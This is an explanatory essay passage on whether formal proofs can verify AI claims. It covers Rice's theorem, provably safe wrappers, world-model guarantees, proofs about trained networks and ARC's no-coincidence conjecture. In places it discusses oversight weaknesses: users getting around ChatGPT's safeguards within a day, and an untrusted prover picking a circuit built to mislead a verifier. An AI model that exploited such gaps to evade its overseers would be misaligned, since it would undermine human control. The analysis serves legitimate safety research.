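The Riemann statement was also written before the proof, which mattered because a prover that writes both can, deliberately or by accident, settle on a statement that is easier to prove than the intended one. If the verifier fixes the statement in advance, the prover can't adapt it. Interactive proofs use the same precaution when they make the prover commit to its answers before it sees the questions. An older statement may still contain an error nobody has noticed, and a capable prover may be the first to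 find and exploit it. The risk is smaller when experts with no stake in the proof wrote the statement and other people have since used their definitions.

Most new results have no such statement already written. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and about 45% came with some Lean code. Xena reports that by 12 November nobody had systematically applied the four tests to them. OpenAI retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors, because if errors were equally common in papers with and without Lean code, three faulty papers would all lack it about 17% of the time.

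### Certainty without understanding

The Lean check makes it almost certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which is enough for some purposes. For example, mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis, and these now hold without that assumption, even if no one understands the proof.

Other uses of a proof require understanding it. The number theorist James Maynard observes in IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo di* that establishing a theorem isn't the same as explaining why it is true, which requires finding the essential ideas in a very long formalization. The Lean code contains every step but doesn't mark which ones matter. Someone who knows the essential ideas can judge which related problems the method might solve and where it would fail.

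Formal proofs can help people reach that understanding. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his because he still had small doubts about the proof. Slides from Lean (2026) recount that Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Because Lean checked every change, they could find out which parts were unnecessary.

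The same process has begun with the Riemann proof. In his announcement, quoted on the blog thezvi, Alpöge says he expects others to simplify it massively. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has already reduced it to about 76,000 lines. At the reading speed used above, a person would take less than a month to read that, instead of 16 years. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods.

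The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk reports that the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

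## Which claims have no proof to check, and what might stand in for one?

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to audit because it is purely about numbers and mathematicians had long agreed on how to state it. Most of what people want to know from an AI system isn't like that. The table sorts claims by how much of each a proof can cover.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a proof can cover | What the verifier takes on trust |
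|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | "this equation has no whole-number solution" | the whole claim | the axioms, and that the formal statement is the intended one |
| Code against a specification | "this program never sends a file without permission" | every run of the program | the specification, the compiler and the hardware |
| Empirical prediction | "this bridge will carry the load" | the calculation from a model | the model and the measurements |
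| An AI system's future conduct | "this system will not deceive its users" | limits in the software around it, such as which files it can open | nearly everything else, including what counts as deceiving |

### A drug dose that is safe on paper

A single piece of advice often mixes several of these kinds. Suppose an AI system recommends 400 mg of a drug every eight hours, says that this dose is safe, and gives three premises:

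- Each dose immediately raises the concentration in the patient's blood by 10 mg per liter.
- The patient's body removes half of the drug every eight hours.
- The drug is harmless below 25 mg per liter.

The drug's concentration peaks at 10 after the first dose, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third. A proof by induction shows that it never exceeds 20. If one peak is at most 20, the concentration halves to at most 10 before the next dose, which adds 10 and brings it to at most 20 again. A small program can check this proof, which holds however long the treatment lasts.

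But if the patient's kidneys work slowly and need 16 hours to remove half of the drug, about 71% remains when the next dose arrives, and the peaks climb towards 34 mg per liter. The proof is still valid, but its second premise is false and the patient is in danger. The third premise comes from experiments, which deduction could not replace. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Calling the dose "safe" also involves a choice, since a limit of 25 mg per liter ignores allergies and other medicines.

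The proof is still useful because it reduces a vague question to three premises that people can test separately. For example, a doctor who couldn't have worked out the dosing schedule can still order a kidney test.

### Rice's theorem

Claims about an AI system's conduct seem to face a more basic obstacle. An AI system is a program, and Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some computable functions have it and others don't, counting functions that give no answer for some inputs.

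The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose that safety depends only on a program's behavior, and that a program that never answers counts as unsafe. (If it counts as safe, the same argument works with the roles reversed.) Take a program Q known to be safe, and any program X with any input w. Build a new program that first runs X on w, ignores the result, and then does whatever Q does. If X halts on w, the new program behaves like Q, so it is safe. Otherwise it never answers, so it is unsafe. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program is safe could therefore decide whether any program halts on a given input, which Turing proved impossible.

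Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes from this and related theorems that no algorithm can certify the safety of an AGI infallibly, completely and tractably. By an AGI he means a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without limit. He also argues against three ways around the result:

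- Restricting the system to finite hardware doesn't help, because no algorithm can decide which properties hold across all possible finite configurations.
- Certifying the system today doesn't help, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself.
- Appointing a second AGI as supervisor doesn't help, because the supervisor then needs certifying too.

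### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right verdict on every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, especially ones designed to make such proofs possible. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though first-order consequence is undecidable. The program in the argument above is hard to judge because it is built around an arbitrary X, and a developer who wants a verdict can avoid building one that way.

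Suppose "safe" means that a program answers within a minute and never recommends a dose above 400 mg. The program can contain any AI model and still be safe if an outer layer stops the model after 50 seconds and replaces a missing answer or a dose above the limit with 0 mg. A proof of safety then only has to cover the outer layer. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes this construction in general form. A judge function tests each output, and a harmless default replaces any output that fails. The paper also notes that developers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems by combining proven parts with operations that preserve the property.

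Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge function. They also warn that a model acting repeatedly as an agent may loop and never reach a final state, so they propose a fixed limit on the number of steps. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss a dangerous sequence, such as three recommendations of 400 mg within an hour, because each would pass on its own.

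Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked by exhaustive search, at least in principle. He objects that an AGI will rewrite itself, so a guarantee has to cover whatever it becomes next. But if the model in the dosing program is allowed to rewrite everything except the outer layer, every later version is provably safe, even though the program's answers keep changing. So he goes too far in saying that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. He accepts elsewhere that his theorem may not apply if the developer restricts the permitted changes, and he counts the restriction as a loss of generality. The theorem doesn't show how much ability a system would lose, which is the important question.

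His result about weak verifiers also has a narrow scope, because it covers only verifiers that observe a program's behavior on a finite list of inputs. He calls these "bounded verification schemes" and states that any such scheme that accepts systems whenever the evidence looks correct will also accept some unsafe ones. Such a scheme could never confirm that a program consisting of the single instruction "answer 0" always answers 0, but anyone who reads the instruction can. The result is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the program and a proof about it.

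*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a different limit, which comes from a mismatch between what a formal system can describe and how much information an individual case contains. More computing power wouldn't remove this limit. But a program with billions of irregular parameters can still have a short safety proof if a simple outer layer is enough to make it safe.

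*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes more cautiously that hardness results limit any general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended conditions, though they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. An overseer therefore can't expect a verdict on every system a developer might train. The developer, or the system itself, has to supply something that comes with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita notes that requiring a proof also blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long.

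### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The third part, which they call a verifier, produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Their verifier has to find the proof as well as check it. In the drug example, the first two premises are the world model and the limit of 25 mg per liter is the specification.

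They grade world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide. The scale for world models starts at having no model and rises through simulators that nobody can inspect, then causal models that experts have audited, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The scale for specifications starts at human judges' intuitions and rises through hand-written rules for a few narrow properties to a complete account of everything people might want.

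Their case for the approach is that testing can't rule out failures nobody has found. They cite ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had people test it for months. They also compare AI with bridges: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

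*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander had no internal bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore reduce the chance of failure from 50% to roughly 40%.

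One example in the same critique is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it can't produce anything harmful. Predicting a new virus's effects precisely would mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 simulated minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A reader replied that the proposal was only for a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That is much more feasible, since it only requires comparing sequences with a list, but people would have to trust that the list is complete.

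Another objection in the critique is that someone who checks a proof about a machine still has to know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof. A person using a chatbot over the internet has no easy way to find out.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This answers the objection in principle, but long plans require a very low error rate. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%. A 99% guarantee requires an error rate of 0.001%.

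They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library responds that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Both points seem right. Moving the problem into premises helps when people can test those premises, as with the kidney test. It helps much less with a claim like "this system will not deceive its users", because nobody knows how to write a checkable model of users and a checkable definition of deception.

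### Progress since 2024

The largest effort described here to put this approach into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to build a language and platform for formal world models and specifications, and to check proof certificates. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that were to seek quantitative guarantees in practical fields. One team wanted to use AI to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries on the power grid. Grid operators had avoided this because nobody could guarantee that it would be safe.

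The programme has since moved from empirical predictions towards claims about code, where a proof can cover much more. ARIA (2025) reports that it abandoned the selection process for one of its technical areas and widened the tooling work to cover software and hardware verification. By May 2026, ARIA had narrowed its focus to those tools and to cybersecurity, and was asking applicants which security-critical systems people could verify today. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI and doesn't say that world models had failed.

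*AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that such proofs could show that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, or that access controls strictly limit what a process can read and write. These limits are useful for an untrusted system, and they don't require anyone to understand its aims. AI coding agents may also make the proofs easy enough to produce for wide use.

Results for AI agents are more modest. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of requirements into formal language usually had correct syntax but often had the wrong meaning. The only approach already in production was monitoring agents while they run, which gives guarantees for only one or a few steps. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead agents to complete tasks safely.

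Another option is to replace part of a neural network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method worked out the network's algorithm, wrote it in Python and proved it correct for all numbers, including those absent from the training data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the limit of this approach with the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write down how she recognizes her mother's face.

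### Proofs about a trained network

When nobody can extract the code, one can try to prove something about the network itself. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the correct answers, which gives its exact accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tests whether understanding a network's internal workings can shorten such proofs. The networks had to name the largest of K numbers. They were transformers, the kind used in language models, but with a single layer and only the attention part.

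Checking by brute force that a network finds the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63, takes about 17 million runs. With ten numbers it takes about 10^18. But if the network works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output, a proof can check that the larger number in each pair gets enough extra attention and that the network copies each number correctly. There are only 4,096 ordered pairs, however many numbers the network has to compare.

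The shorter proof usually establishes less. It has to assume the worst about the combinations it skips, so it might guarantee a much lower accuracy than the network really has. The experiments gave preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs. A guarantee close to the true accuracy also indicates that the explanation behind it is faithful to the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two later papers on the method, therefore presents the method as a way to grade explanations by their accuracy and simplicity.

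Small irregular errors are the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. An explanation describes each part of a network only approximately, and the errors have no pattern that could shorten the proof. Suppose 100 such errors each change a result by up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. A proof can't assume they cancel, so it has to allow for a total of 1. These allowances compound across layers and can make the bound worthless. The networks in the experiments also lacked standard components of language models, such as the layers that process each position separately.

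Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with "typical-case heuristic guarantees", in which one may assume that errors cancel unless there is a reason to think they don't.

### Heuristic arguments

A heuristic argument estimates whether something is true by treating quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. New information can therefore overturn a heuristic argument, but not a valid proof. For example, the earlier estimate for random formulas was heuristic, and it fails once we learn that someone picked the clauses to fit a chosen solution.

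The Alignment Research Center wants to make such arguments precise enough for a program to check. Mark Xu, one of its researchers, describes one planned use in an interview with Filan (2023). A program with an account of how a network normally produces its good behavior could raise an alarm when the network produced an answer in an unusual way. The center also hopes to estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic behavior, which might never occur in a million tests. Its explanations don't have to be understandable to people, so a program would have to check them.

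All this assumes that an explanation exists. The center thinks one does, based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. A trained network's success is a similar coincidence, since a network with random parameters would do far worse.

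### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a formal version of this idea for reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. A circuit C that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

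For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, about one in 1,024 of them, or roughly 1,024 in total, would also end in ten zeros. The probability that none would is about 10^−445, so a circuit with this property is very unlikely to have it by chance. But some circuits have it for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

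The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

- For every C with the property P(C), there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The center suggests generating a random circuit with n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned bits and applies a random one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

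The advice plays the role of a proof, and the first condition is the same completeness that a system of short proofs would need. The second is much weaker than soundness. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. To see the connection, take any ordinary circuit D that answers 0 or 1. Build a reversible circuit that leaves its input alone when D answers 1 and reverses the last n bits when D answers 0. It has the property exactly when D never answers 1, so short proofs of the property would give short proofs of unsatisfiability. (The center's footnote says "satisfiable" here, but its own construction gives "unsatisfiable".)

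V may therefore accept some false claims, which the center thinks is inevitable. Some circuits leave their first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. About 37% of these circuits have the property by chance, and V must accept all of them. If nothing visible distinguishes them from the other 63%, V must accept those as well.

The conjecture has a serious limitation for oversight. If it is true, V rejects most random circuits, but an untrusted prover chooses its circuit and could look for one of the exceptions. Heuristic arguments may be enough to explain a network produced by ordinary training, but the conjecture alone gives no protection against a network designed to mislead the verifier.

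### Evidence for and against the conjecture

The evidence for the conjecture is slight. Eric Neyman, who works at the center, reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with the property had a very obvious structure that explained it. The explanation could be much harder to describe for larger circuits. The center expects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

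Earlier versions of the conjecture failed for uninteresting reasons. One version was about circuits that always output 1, which V could have tested on a few random inputs without any advice. The current version avoids this problem because, for large n, a few random inputs would almost never reveal that a circuit lacks the property. The center says a cleverer kind of sampling might still make the conjecture trivial. Its researcher Jacob Hilton adds that the center would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had the property, since having it would then be no great coincidence.

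Some researchers doubt the underlying idea. In *Refuting NCP*, the blogger awestover expects it to hold for "squishy" systems, roughly those with a compressed description, but not in general. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. Anyone who doubts the stronger version therefore has reason to doubt the conjecture or the assumption.

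The center has also taken up the more practical goal of estimating how often a model does something very rare. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes attempts in which methods that used the model's internal structure did better than simple random testing. The researchers have since conjectured that anything one can estimate by random sampling can be estimated at least as well from a system's structure. They are studying this in simple, untrained networks with random parameters.
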